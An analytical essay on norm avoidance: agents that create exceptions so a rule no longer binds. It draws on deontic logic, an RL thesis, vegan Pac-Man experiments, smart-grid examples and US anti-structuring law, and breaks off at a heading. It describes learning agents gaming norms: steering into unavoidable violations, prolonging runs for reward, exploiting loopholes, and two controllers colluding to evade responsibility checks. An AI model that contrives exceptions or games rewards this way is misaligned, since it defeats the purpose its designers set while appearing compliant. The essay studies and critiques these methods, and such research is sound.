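# Telling whether an agent defeated a norm on purpose: symbolic models of intention and their rivals

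## What it means to defeat a norm, and where intention comes in

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits something, such as a traffic law, a holiday park regulation or the custom of queuing. Most norms have exceptions, and some exceptions depend on facts that the people under the norm can change. Someone who wants to do what the norm forbids can change those facts so that an exception applies, then go ahead without breaking any rule. Computer scientists have seen the same behaviour in agents (programs that choose their own actions) built to follow norms. In *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) call it norm avoidance when an agent keeps to the formal rules but defeats their purpose. From outside, this can look exactly like the honest use of an exception. The difference is what the agent was trying to do, and researchers have proposed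 very different ways of finding that out.

During the 2020 lockdown, Spain's state of emergency barred people from going out to stretch their legs but allowed them to take a dog for a brief walk. A dog became a "get-out-of-jail card", in the words of Medical Xpress' *Walking the dog* (2020), and some owners offered theirs for hire. Suppose that two people adopt dogs in the same week. Ana has never wanted an animal and gets a dog only so that she can go out. Marc had been looking for a dog since the autumn and would have adopted one that week with or without a lockdown. Both now walk round the block every evening, and neither breaks the decree. Alcaraz (2026) uses the same example in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms. According to Alcaraz, adopting a dog to get outside technically complies with the rule but disrespects its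 spirit, while a person who already had the dog, or wanted it for reasons unconnected with going out, does nothing wrong.

The Spanish authorities did act against dog rental. Taipei Times (2020) reported that the Civil Guard sanctioned a man who had repeatedly advertised his dogs for rent on Facebook, on the ground that the decree let people out to walk only their own dogs. He faced a fine of 500 to 5,000 euros. Limiting the exception to owned dogs works against rental because an officer can check whether a dog is rented or owned, but it doesn't catch Ana, who owns her dog. A stricter clause, such as one covering only dogs acquired before the lockdown, would catch both her and Marc. Alcaraz likewise argues that a law against norm avoidance would probably stop genuine dog lovers from adopting, and that a law that depended on people's reasons would be hard to apply because people can lie about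 them.

It is unclear how many people, like Ana, adopted a dog to escape the restrictions. Alcaraz attributes a worldwide rise in dog adoptions partly to this motive, but the evidence is thin. One work he cites, *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Spark a Public Interest in Pet Adoption?* (Ho, Hussain and Sparagano, 2021), measured Google searches, which peaked between April and May 2020, well above their five-year average. That shows interest in pets but not the reason for it. *Characterizing Pet Acquisition and Retention During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that American shelters and rescues recorded fewer adoptions in 2020 than in 2019. The dog example is best treated as a thought experiment based on a real decree.

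### Broken rules and rules with exceptions

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It writes O(p) for "p ought to be the case", F(p) for "p is forbidden" and P(p) for "p is permitted". It usually defines these in terms of one another, so p is forbidden when not-p is obligatory, and permitted when not-p is not obligatory. A conditional norm takes a second argument, so O(p | q) means that p ought to be the case if q is.

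Logicians have had a standard example for exceptions since the 1990s. Prakken and Sergot (1996), in *Contrary-to-duty obligations*, imagined the regulations for a set of holiday cottages, and they repeat them in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*:

1. Cottages may not have fences.
2. Any fence that goes up all the same has to be white.
3. Seaside cottages are allowed a fence.

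An owner by the sea who puts up a fence has violated nothing, because rule 3 makes an exception to rule 1 for that cottage. An owner inland who puts up a white fence has done what rule 2 requires but has still broken rule 1, and still owes any fine for breaking it. Logicians call rule 2 a contrary-to-duty obligation, an instruction for people who have already broken another rule. The textbook example is "do not kill, but if you kill, kill gently". Some logicians had proposed to handle such pairs by letting the second rule switch off the first. Prakken and Sergot object that the gentle killer violates the rule against killing while obeying the rule about gentleness, and a logic that switches off the first rule cannot express this.

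So a program that checks conduct against norms has to tell a rule like 3 from a rule like 2, and the obvious criterion fails. That criterion is specificity: the rule with the narrower condition wins. It gives the right answer for table manners, where "do not eat with your fingers" yields to "if you are served asparagus, eat with your fingers". Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, a survey of such examples, show where it breaks down. In their version of the regulations a dog replaces the sea, and the third rule becomes an obligation:

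- O(no fence)
- O(white fence | fence)
- O(white fence | dog)

The second and third rules both have a narrower condition than the flat ban, and both contradict it. If specificity were the only test, both would count as exceptions, and nobody with a white fence could violate the ban. Parent and van der Torre set out a remedy that also checks whether someone could meet the rule's condition and still obey the ban. A household can have a dog and no fence, so the dog rule can be an exception. But any household that meets the condition of the white-fence rule already has a fence and has therefore broken the ban, so that rule only covers what the household should do given the violation.

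Alcaraz defines three terms for such cases. Given an obligation O(p) and a permission P(not-p | q), O(p) is defeated whenever q holds, and the pair can be rewritten as the single norm "unless q, p ought to be the case". Non-compliance means that p does not hold, whether or not the obligation still binds. Violation means non-compliance with a norm that has not been defeated. Alcaraz notes that non-compliance and violation are usually treated as the same thing. Distinguishing them separates the two fence owners, since the one with a fence by the sea does not comply with rule 1 but does not violate it, while the one with a fence inland fails to comply and also violates it. Ana and Marc are in the same position as the seaside owner, because both are outdoors, contrary to the ban, but the dog has defeated the ban for each of them.

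These definitions don't refer to how q came to hold. This hardly matters when q is that the cottage is by the sea, since few people will move a house to the coast for the sake of a fence. It matters much more when q is that there is a dog, because anyone who wants a fence can get a dog.

Parent and van der Torre discuss an inference pattern, Forbidden Conflict, that comes close to forbidding people to create the exception. Roughly, if A ought to be the case, but not-A ought to be the case in situation B, then one ought not to bring about B. Their example is a woman who has promised to come to a birthday party but does not want to go. She leaves her coffee machine on before setting out, then goes home during the party to prevent a disaster. Her duty to prevent it serves as her excuse for cutting the visit short. Forbidden Conflict implies that she ought not to have created the danger, and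 Parent and van der Torre think nobody will contest that deliberately leaving the machine on was already a violation.

The verdict is right, but the formula has no term for "on purpose", which causes a problem when it is applied to the regulations with the dog. If there ought to be no fence, and there ought to be a white fence if there is a dog, it follows that there ought to be no dog. That conclusion applies to every dog owner, including those who have never thought about fences. Without a notion of purpose, the logic must either allow the contrived exception or ban the innocent one as well. Parent and van der Torre do not claim that this pattern of inference is valid everywhere. They report an earlier argument that it holds only for prima facie obligations, which are duties that stay in force even when a weightier duty outranks them.

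Alcaraz describes a related difficulty in computing. When a permission contradicts an obligation, one can read the permission as a true exception, so that non-compliance is not a violation, or read the obligation as prima facie, so that non-compliance is an excusable violation. He doubts that a program can easily settle which reading applies without more expert knowledge than his own methods use, and he suggests studying agents' intentions "at the symbolic level".

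### Means, ends and side effects

The words for what goes on inside an agent need fixing before that suggestion can be assessed. Ana will do for the examples.

- A belief is something that the agent takes to be true. Ana believes that people with dogs may go out.
- A goal is a state of affairs that the agent wants. Ana wants to be outdoors in the evening.
- An intention is an outcome that the agent acts to bring about, and does not merely foresee. Ana intends to own a dog.
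- An end is an intended outcome that the agent wants for itself. For Ana this is the walk.
- A means is an intended outcome that the agent brings about because it leads to something else. For Ana this is the dog, and so is the lifting of the ban.
- A side effect is an outcome that the agent causes, perhaps knowingly, but does not act in order to bring about. Ana's sofa is now covered in hair.

The same outcome can be a means for one person and a side effect for another. Ana got the dog so that the ban would be lifted. Marc lifted the ban by exactly the same act, and he may well have known that he would. He may even have been pleased, but that does not mean he acted for that purpose. So asking whether an agent foresaw the exception is a poor substitute for asking whether the agent intended it, at least when the agent is as well informed as Marc.

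Real motives are often mixed. Someone who adopts a dog might want the dog a little and the walk a lot, and might not have adopted it for either reason alone. Any method for detecting intention has to classify such cases somehow, and the cases below include a mild form of the problem. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed much fuller theories of intention for BDI agents, which are programs built from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, but the six terms above are enough to state the question.

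The last distinction is how an agent stores its beliefs, goals and plans, if it stores them at all. In a symbolic representation, they are explicit statements that a person or a program can read and reason over. A household robot's memory might contain the line "get dog, in order to go outside", and an inspector who found it would know the robot's reason for getting the dog. A sub-symbolic representation spreads information over the numerical weights and activations of a trained network. Such a robot might have a million weights that together produce the output "get dog", with no single line that gives the reason.

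Alcaraz describes a similar divide in the research on agents that follow norms. Top-down approaches write norms out in deontic logic. They allow transparent deductions about what an agent ought to do, but they struggle in large environments where the consequences of an action are uncertain. Bottom-up approaches learn from data or from trial and error, with penalties for forbidden acts. They cope better with complexity but give no guarantee about what the system has learnt. He thinks nobody can realistically answer some questions about such opaque systems, including whether they can deliberately violate a norm. His own design is a hybrid in which a symbolic reasoning engine works out whether a norm applies in a given situation and a learner picks the actions.

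The symbolic half of a hybrid like this contains the norms, so an inspector can see that a certain fact has defeated a certain prohibition and trace the argument that led there. The learner consists of numerical estimates of what each action will bring, which do not record what an action is for. The call to study intentions at the symbolic level concerns the agent's purposes, so symbolic norms alone do not meet it.

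Alcaraz also claims that artificial agents, unlike people, cannot have insincere or instrumental intentions, which would make the whole problem smaller if it were true. The claim about insincerity is reasonable for a simple learner that makes no statements about itself. The claim about instrumental intentions is hard to reconcile with one of his own examples, in which an agent does one thing for the sake of another by using less energy than it needs so that it can buy more.

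### The energy controller

The example comes from a smart grid, an electricity network in which software manages supply and demand. In Alcaraz's version, an agent takes energy from a shared pool. A norm restricts its purchases from the national grid unless it has taken less than the optimal amount from the pool. The agent deliberately takes slightly too little, buys and stores energy while it is cheap, and profits when prices rise. In a companion case, the agent consumes too little because it shares some of the energy with its neighbours, and it also buys energy from the national grid.

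The five versions below adapt the two cases, using fixed numbers to make them easier to compare and splitting them up to show distinctions that the originals leave open. The versions, their figures, and the totals and verdicts calculated from them do not appear in the thesis.

A controller runs the energy supply of one building and needs 10 units from the shared pool. The norm forbids it to buy energy from the national grid for storage, unless its draw from the pool has left it short. A shortage costs the controller 1. Stored energy is worth 4 to it. A forbidden purchase costs it 10. With nobody else involved it has four options:

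- draw 10 and buy nothing, for a total of 0
- draw 10 and buy anyway, for 4 - 10 = -6
- draw 8 and buy nothing, for -1
- draw 8 and buy, for -1 + 4 = 3

The penalty makes open defiance the worst option on the list, but it does not affect the last option, which is the best.

The first version, the loophole, is this last option. The pool has 10 units on offer, and the controller draws 8 in order to buy. The shortage is useful to the controller only because it lifts the ban.

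In genuine sharing, the controller draws only 8 of its 10 units and leaves 2 in the pool for a neighbour, whose comfort is worth 6 to it. The controller is now short, so the exception applies and it buys, for a total of -1 + 6 + 4 = 9. It would have shared even if a shortage did not lift the ban, because -1 + 6 = 5 is still better than the 0 it would get by keeping everything.

The pretext version has the same gift, neighbour and purchase, but the gift is worth only 0.5 to the controller. The total is -1 + 0.5 + 4 = 3.5, slightly more than the 3 of the bare loophole, so the controller has a reason to give the units away rather than merely leave them. Without the exception, however, sharing would bring -1 + 0.5 = -0.5, and the controller would keep its 10 units. This is the mild case of mixed motives, in which the controller cares about the neighbour a little, but not enough to accept the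 shortage.

In the outside shortage, the controller asks for 10 units but the pool delivers only 8. The controller then buys, as the norm allows, for a total of -1 + 4 = 3.

In the last version, the controller makes a mistake. It draws 10 units, so it is not short, but a faulty meter reports 8. The controller therefore believes it is allowed to buy, and does. It calculates that it ends up with 3, but it actually ends up with 4 - 10 = -6.

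| Version | Units drawn | Reason for the shortage | Total | Ban defeated? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole | 8 | the controller wants to buy | 3 | yes | no |
| Genuine sharing | 8 | a gift worth 6 to it | 9 | yes | no |
| Pretext | 8 | a gift worth 0.5 to it | 3.5 | yes | no |
| Outside shortage | 8 | the pool ran low | 3 | yes | no |
| Mistake | 10 | none; the meter is wrong | -6 | no | yes |

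The last row depends on how defeat is defined. Alcaraz defines it by what can be inferred from a knowledge base, the set of statements that a system treats as true. If the faulty reading enters the knowledge base, the system will infer a shortage and treat the ban as defeated. In the energy example, defeat depends on the actual facts, not the meter reading, so the ban still applies and the purchase violates it. A supervisor who relied on the same meter would not notice the violation.

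Suppose an auditor receives the controller's log, with one entry for the draw and one for the purchase. The first four versions can all produce the same two entries, 8 units drawn and energy bought. The fifth produces them too if the log takes its figures from the faulty meter. An auditor who has a correct meter and looks for violations will find only the honest mistake, and will pass the loophole and the pretext. This result is correct, because the mistaken purchase was forbidden and the other four were allowed. But the check only compares the facts with the norm, so it does not show what the controller was trying to achieve.

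Better records would distinguish some of these cases. A log of the controller's requests would identify the outside shortage, because there it asked for all 10 units. The neighbour's supply would separate the two sharing versions from the bare loophole. But no record of events can distinguish genuine sharing from the pretext, because the events are identical and the only difference is that one controller values the gift at 6 and the other at 0.5. The controller's totals aren't a reliable guide either, since the total is 3 both in the loophole, where the controller intended the result, and in the outside shortage, where the result was bad luck.

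The loophole and the pretext differ from the other versions in the role that the exception played in bringing about the shortage. Any method for detecting norm avoidance therefore has to determine, for each of the five versions, whether the controller brought the exception about for the sake of what it permits. Neither causation nor knowledge is enough to settle this. If we blame the controller whenever it caused the shortage itself, we correctly excuse the outside shortage, but we condemn genuine sharing along with the loophole and the pretext. If we blame it whenever it knew that the shortage would lift the ban, we can still condemn the generous controller, which may know this and take advantage of it afterwards but would have given the units away regardless.

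## Reinforcement learning agents that create their own exceptions

Alcaraz came across norm avoidance while testing reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trying out actions and collecting numerical rewards. Such an agent learns a policy, the function that gives its action in each state. Many of these agents choose actions using Q-values, where Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total reward still to come if the agent takes action a in state s and does as well as it can afterwards. None of this records what an action is for. Alcaraz and colleagues have proposed remedies that add further Q-values, for compliance and for exceptions, and are meant to detect contrived exceptions without a model of intention.

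### A Pac-Man that may not eat ghosts

A variant of the arcade game Pac-Man illustrates the problem. In the original game, Pac-Man moves through a maze, eating food pellets for points and avoiding ghosts. A power pellet temporarily lets him eat the ghosts for 200 points each. In the "vegan" variant, a norm forbids eating ghosts. Alcaraz describes a version with one exception, which allows Pac-Man to eat an orange ghost to protect himself when he is next to it. The exception was meant as a last resort, but no rule forbids walking up to a ghost, and eating one still earns points. An agent that maximises its score therefore has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

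The vegan game comes from earlier work on how to make a trained agent obey norms at all. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues gave a Pac-Man agent a module that removes forbidden moves before the agent chooses. At every step, this normative supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are edible, and the list of possible moves. It turns these into facts for a theorem prover, a program that derives what follows from a set of statements. The prover uses defeasible deontic logic, a deontic logic whose rules allow exceptions.

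One rule in the norm base forbids eating ghosts. Another, which the supervisor generates anew for each position, makes a move north count as eating a ghost if an edible ghost is close enough to end up in the same cell. The prover then derives that moving north is forbidden, the supervisor removes that move from the options, and the agent takes the remaining move with the highest Q-value. If no permitted move is left, the supervisor scores each move by the number of rules it would satisfy minus the number it would break, and passes the "lesser evil" to the agent.

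The supervisor works well for a plain ban. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) ran batches of 1,000 games with an agent that had learnt to hunt ghosts. The agent ate about 1.7 ghosts per game without the supervisor and about 0.04 with it, and won about 91% of its games either way.

Alcaraz cites that paper for the orange-ghost exception, but none of the paper's eight sets of norms contains that exception. Two contain exceptions that Pac-Man can bring about, but only by first breaking the ban on eating ghosts. In the "all-or-nothing" version, a Pac-Man that has eaten one ghost may eat any other for the rest of the game. In the "switch" version, it may eat another ghost of the same colour. Over 1,000 games, the agent broke the all-or-nothing ban 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. It broke the switch ban 57 times and ate 68 ghosts.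 Under the plain ban, it ate about 43.

Neufeld and colleagues attribute the rise in violations to the learner, which could collect more reward after a first violation and so learnt to steer into places where eating a ghost was unavoidable, such as a corridor with an edible ghost on either side. If that is right, the agent was creating its own exceptions, because the supervisor permits unavoidable violations. But the evidence is weak, since chance alone would often produce a gap like that between 43 and 55.

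A more basic limit is that the supervisor checks only the next move. Walking up to an orange ghost violates nothing, and once Pac-Man is there, the theorem prover will correctly derive that the exception applies. The obvious fix is to forbid the approach as well. Neufeld and colleagues tried something similar by closing off the cells that hold the power pellets, without which ghosts never become edible. Pac-Man then ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9% of its games. Part of the drop came from a policy that had learnt without the new rule and kept choosing moves that the supervisor then blocked, so Pac-Man sometimes stood still until a ghost caught it. The fix also bans the step that makes the exception possible, whatever the reason for taking it. Forbidden Conflict, the inference pattern that would forbid a household to own a dog because dogs affect the rule on fences, has the same fault.

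### Compliance, defeat and responsibility as numbers

Chapter 5 of Alcaraz's thesis moves the norms into the learner, so that the agent can take account of exceptions it is about to create. The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next. Alcaraz adds three functions, each of which gives a number for a single transition, meaning a step from state s by action a to state s':

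- C is 0 if the transition complies with norm n, and -1 if it does not.
- D is 0 if n still binds, and -1 if an exception has defeated it.
- G is 1 if the transition reaches a given objective, and 0 otherwise. The objectives are the tasks that the designer expects the agent to accomplish.

Violation follows from C and D:

V = min(0, C - D)

The energy controller, which may buy energy for storage only if it is short, shows why this works. If it draws all 10 units and buys anyway, C is -1 and D is 0, so V is -1, a violation. If it is short and buys, C and D are both -1 and V is 0. If it is short and buys nothing, C - D is +1, and the minimum lowers this to 0. Without the minimum, the controller would earn credit for obeying a norm that no longer applies.

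The agent learns a separate Q-function for each of these quantities. An ordinary Q-value for reward adds up everything that the agent expects to collect. For defeat, Alcaraz replaces the sum with a minimum:

Q_D(s, a) ← Q_D(s, a) + α · [min(D(s, a, s'), max Q_D(s', a')) - Q_D(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a' available in the next state. The update uses a minimum instead of a sum because D returns -1 at every step while the norm stays defeated. For example, if a fallen tree has blocked a road and so lifted a ban before the agent arrives, the agent might be able to finish its journey in either three steps or five. With a sum and no discounting, the routes would score -3 and -5, and an agent that took the longer one would seem to have made the defeat worse. With a minimum, both score -1. In a deterministic environment, Q_D is 0 if the agent can still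 keep the norm in force after the action, and -1 if it cannot.

An agent is responsible for the defeat of a norm if it takes action a in state s when another available action x has Q_D(s, x) > Q_D(s, a), meaning that it could have done more to keep the norm in force. If all available actions have the same Q_D value, the agent is not responsible. The agent retains this judgment in later steps because the step that creates an exception usually comes before the step that uses it. Alcaraz then defines a second compliance function, C†, which counts non-compliance only when the agent is responsible for the defeat.

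The comparison does not take into account the agent's reasons for choosing a over x or the size of the difference. Where outcomes depend on chance, even a slight rise in the probability of defeat is enough to make the agent responsible. If the pool ran low on 2% of evenings and 1% of mornings, a controller that drew in the evening, for whatever reason, would be responsible for the shortage. Learnt Q-values also contain estimation error, so two actions that are really equal will seldom have exactly equal scores.

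### Three orderings and six situations

An agent with several Q-functions needs a way to rank them. Alcaraz uses lexicographic selection, which works like alphabetical order: the agent keeps only the actions that score best on the first quantity, uses the second to choose among those, and so on. He proposes three rankings, in which Q_R stands for reward:

- Lex: Q_V, Q_C†, Q_R
- Lex-C (for "compliant"): Q_V, Q_C†, Q_G, Q_C, Q_R
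- Lex-O (for "opportunist"): Q_V, Q_C‡, Q_G, Q_C, Q_R

Lex, Lex-C and Lex-O all give first priority to minimising violations. Lex then minimises non-compliance with norms that the agent itself has defeated, and then pursues reward. It is the easiest to set up because it needs no list of objectives. Lex-C adds the objectives, followed by compliance with all norms, including those that an outside cause has defeated. Lex-O replaces C† with C‡, which does not penalise an exception the agent has created if, at some earlier point, the agent took a path that was the best way to one of its objectives, involved no violation, and did not require it to disregard any norm that it had itself defeated.

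The thesis tests these rankings on six small, deterministic situations, in which each action has exactly one outcome. Two concern a car that may drive on the pavement only if the road is blocked. Two are smart-grid situations, on which the energy controller is based. In the last two, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is late, and it can make itself late by waiting for more passengers.

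| Situation | Conduct the thesis marks as correct | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked road, no way round | drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Blocked road, longer detour | take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| Smart grid, loophole | draw the full amount, do not buy | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Smart grid, sharing | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
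| Tram at an ordinary stop | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tram at a busy stop | wait, keep to the limit, shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct | | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Lex and Lex-C lead to different choices when a detour is available. The obstacle has already defeated the ban on driving on the pavement, and the car did not put it there, so under Lex using the pavement carries no penalty and the car takes that quicker route. Under Lex-C the car takes the detour, because both routes reach the destination but only the detour complies with the ban. When there is no detour, the car still uses the pavement under Lex-C, because reaching the objective ranks above complying with a norm that no longer binds.

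In the sharing situation, Lex and Lex-C allow the gift to the neighbours but then block the purchase, because the agent is responsible for its own shortage. Lex-O treats helping the neighbours as an objective in its own right. Because the agent could achieve that objective without buying anything, Lex-O excuses the shortage and allows the purchase. At the busy stop, picking up the extra passengers also makes the tram late for a good reason. But the tram can make up time by stopping more briefly at the next, quieter stop, and under all three rankings the agent does this rather than speed.

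A score of six out of six is weaker evidence than it seems, because Alcaraz wrote the situations, the rankings and the verdicts, and each refinement handles a situation that the simpler ranking gets wrong. To his credit, he records the worse path when a ranking leaves two tied. He also concedes that readers may disagree about the sharing case. If the right conduct there is to share and not buy, Lex-C scores six while Lex and Lex-O score five, so the choice between Lex-C and Lex-O depends entirely on one moral judgement.

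The reward-only agent is also a poor baseline. It breaks the norm in both smart-grid situations and at the busy stop, since nothing in its reward discourages this. It creates and uses an exception only at the ordinary stop. The thesis does not compare these results with the agent most prone to norm avoidance, which is one that minimises violations first and then maximises reward. In the energy controller's case, such an agent would use the loophole.

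### What the definition counts as avoidance

Alcaraz offers a formal definition of norm avoidance, which he calls preliminary. A transition is norm avoidant if a norm is defeated, the transition does not comply with it, and "at least one" of two conditions is not met:

- External causes defeated the norm, and no other path to one of the agent's goals complies with it.
- The defeat happened on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant path leaves the norm in force.

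Read literally, the definition treats conduct as innocent only if it meets both conditions. The car on the blocked road with no way round then counts as norm avoidant. An outside cause defeated the ban, but the car fails the condition about compliant paths because it has no fully compliant path to its destination. The agent that shares its energy and then buys also fails, because it created the shortage itself. Yet the thesis marks both as correct. The definition should probably say that conduct is norm avoidant when it meets neither condition, so that meeting either one is enough to excuse the agent. This fits Alcaraz's accompanying explanation that the agent should not be responsible for the defeat or, if it is, should have "legitimate intentions", such as another task that it could not achieve without defeating the norm.

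The correction does not resolve the case of the car with a detour available. If that car drives on the pavement, it counts as norm avoidant because it could have taken a compliant route, even though it did nothing to create the exception. Elsewhere Alcaraz describes norm avoidance as defeating a norm on purpose in order not to comply with it later, which the car has not done. It has used an exception more than the rule's author would have liked. A better rule would address this by allowing driving on the pavement only if the road is blocked and there is no way round. Redrafting the rule is much less effective against an agent that creates the exception itself, as the case of the dog walkers showed.

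The explanation uses the phrase "legitimate intentions", but the formal conditions refer only to causes, goals and available paths. An intention counts as legitimate if the path leads to a listed goal, whatever the agent's reason for choosing that path.

Alcaraz also treats norm avoidance and reward hacking as separate problems that can occur together. In reward hacking, an agent optimises an imperfect measure of what its designers want and fails at the task they intended. An agent that avoids norms still accomplishes its task, but in a way that nobody expected; for example, a Pac-Man agent that stalks orange ghosts may still win the game.

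The boundary between norm avoidance and reward hacking is not that firm. If the designers' real standard includes leaving ghosts alone, then the written ban with its exception only approximates that standard, and the ghost hunter does badly by the real one. Norm avoidance would then be a kind of reward hacking, though a distinctive kind, because the agent exploits an exception that someone included for a good reason. Designers can often correct a faulty reward once they notice the fault, but deleting the exception would harm the agents that need it.

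### The energy controller's five versions

The formulas can also be used to judge the five versions of the energy controller, though the thesis does not do this. The genuine-sharing and pretext versions differ only in what the gift to the neighbour is worth to the controller, which is 6 in genuine sharing and 0.5 in the pretext.

Under the responsibility test, a controller that draws 8 units is responsible in the loophole, genuine sharing and the pretext, whether it did so for profit or for its neighbour. It could have drawn 10, which would have kept the ban in force, so Q_D is 0 for drawing 10 and -1 for drawing 8. The test correctly clears the controller in the outside shortage, because it would have been short whatever it asked for. In the mistake, the norm still binds, so there is no defeat to be responsible for, and V correctly records a violation if it is computed from the true facts.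 But the controller relies on its faulty meter when it chooses, and it would be free to buy under all three rankings.

| Version | Responsible for a defeat? | Lex and Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole | yes | no purchase | no purchase |
| Genuine sharing | yes | no purchase | purchase |
| Pretext | yes | no purchase | purchase |
| Outside shortage | no | purchase | purchase |
| Mistake | no, nothing is defeated | purchase, on a false reading | purchase, on a false reading |

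Lex and Lex-C restrict generous agents as severely as cunning ones. The genuine sharer still gives its units away but may not buy, so it ends up with 5 instead of 9. Lex-C also has an odd effect in the pretext case, because helping the neighbour, if it is a listed objective, ranks above reward. The controller then gives the units away and finishes with -0.5, although keeping them would have scored higher on its own values.

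Lex-O forgives the genuine sharer, but it also forgives the controller that shares as a pretext. In both versions the neighbour's supply is a listed objective, drawing 8 is the way to provide it, and the controller could stop there without buying. G returns 1 for a completed gift whether the controller values it at 6 or at 0.5. Those values are available in the reward function, but the test for forgiveness does not use them. One could use them to work out whether the controller would have shared without the exception, which is the idea behind the causal tests discussed later.

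The verdict therefore depends on the designer's list of approved objectives. If the designer removes the neighbour from it, Lex-O blocks the genuine sharer too. If the designer adds an objective that any small draw would satisfy, such as keeping a reserve in the pool, the bare loophole becomes acceptable. This arrangement is partly defensible, since a designer is entitled to decide what a controller is for. But the list can show only that the conduct served an approved purpose, as the pretext controller's does, and not that the controller acted for that purpose.

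These results follow the thesis's explanation of Lex-O, in which a single path must both reach the objective and remain compliant. The printed formulas are more lenient because they calculate each Q-value from its own best continuation. This matters if the controller draws first and decides later whether to buy. Drawing 8 then counts as an ideal first step towards storing energy, which assumes the controller will buy, and as involving no expected non-compliance, which assumes it won't. The formulas accept both assumptions even though they contradict each other. If storing energy is a listed objective, Lex-O therefore excuses the shortage and allows the bare loophole for its full 3.

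Lex fails differently. It draws 8 because its reward estimate assumes it will make the purchase. It then refuses to buy because it is responsible for the shortage, and ends up with -1 when it could have had 0. Alcaraz's own loophole case does not reveal this problem because the agent there chooses its consumption and purchase together. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps would solve it.

### Exceptions in later work, and agents that help each other

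De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt in 2019 to keep learning agents safe, and named it after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. It gives the agent extra reward when the agent's history satisfies a formula in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time. Neufeld and others have since adapted the technique to norms. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found that an agent rewarded for complying with a conditional norm prolonged its run to collect more reward. The agent also counted as complying whenever the norm was not in force, so it earned a reward at every step without a violation. The researchers therefore switched to punishing violations.

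The switch removes the reward for dawdling, but an agent can still escape the punishment by creating an exception. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) treats each norm as a separate objective, calculates the necessary punishments automatically and guarantees that the best policies minimise violations in order of priority. In that system, an exception exempts the agent from an obligation whenever a certain condition holds, no matter who brought the condition about. The guarantee does not prevent the energy controller's loophole, because using the loophole violates no norm.

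Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, use the same kind of exception in agents that run on neural networks. They also describe a weakness of strict rankings that is relevant to Lex and its variants. When some risk of breaking a high-priority norm is always present, an agent may give up its task and ignore every lower-priority norm to reduce that risk slightly. Alcaraz mentions a tolerance margin at each step of the ranking as a possible remedy, but a margin on the violation score would also let the agent accept a small risk of real violations.

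None of these methods deals with agents that work together. Alcaraz notes that two or more agents might defeat each other's norms, but his approach covers only an agent that defeats a norm itself. For example, two buildings might share a pool, each with its own energy controller. Each controller drains the pool just before the other's turn, so both are always short and both are allowed to buy. Neither could have avoided its own shortage by drawing differently, so neither is responsible for the defeat of its own ban. Neither controller's Q-functions distinguish this scheme from an outside shortage.

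Alcaraz does not claim to have settled the matter, and he calls for studying intentions at the symbolic level at the end of this chapter. He also suggests trying other definitions of responsibility, some of which may be more relevant legally.

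## How the law grades purpose, and logics that copy it

Since 1986, American banking law has included a rule that depends on people's reasons, the kind Alcaraz thought was hard to apply. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, so the norm has an exception for deposits of $10,000 or less. A customer with $18,000 can make the exception apply by depositing $9,000 at each of two banks. Neither bank has broken the reporting rule, and the customer was never subject to it. Congress responded by making this kind of avoidance, known as structuring, an offence in itself.

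The relevant section, the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, forbids anyone to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. It carries up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Two deposits of $9,000 remain legal for anyone who makes them for another reason, such as a shopkeeper who banks each day's takings. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. MacPherson* (2005), a ruling by the federal appeals court that covers New York, the judges listed three things that prosecutors must prove:

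1. The defendant structured transactions.
2. The defendant knew that banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000.
3. The defendant intended to evade that requirement.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court briefly added a fourth. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 after an evening of blackjack, and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. When staff said they would have to report the payment, he went around the local banks and bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 at each. A jury convicted him of structuring, but the Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four. The law at that time punished only people who broke the rule "willfully", and the majority took this to require that Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the banks' duty to report and set out to defeat it.

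The majority argued that avoiding a rule is often innocent. In 1873 the Court had described a debtor who paid $20 with two $10 checks to avoid a two-cent duty on checks of $20 or more, and had seen no fraud in it. The majority also noted that many Americans give a relative $10,000 on 31 December and the same again the next day, to stay under the annual limit for reporting gifts. Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, replied that Ratzlaf's purpose already separated him from people who split their deposits innocently.

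Congress sided with the dissenters and removed the willfulness requirement in September of the same year. By then, the ruling had forced the government to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence that the defendants knew structuring was a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, a guide for prosecutors. Prosecutors must now prove that the defendant knew of the rule he or she avoided, but not that the defendant knew avoiding it was illegal. A similar test for the energy controller would require it to know that a shortage lifts the ban on buying, but not that anyone would object.

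"Purpose" in this offence seems to cover means as well as ends. One of the majority's examples was a person who makes small deposits for fear that the bank's reports will attract burglars. This person's end is to be safe from burglars, and preventing the report is only a means to that end. The majority thought it wrong to treat such a person as a felon, but the amended law appears to do so.

### Inferring purpose from conduct

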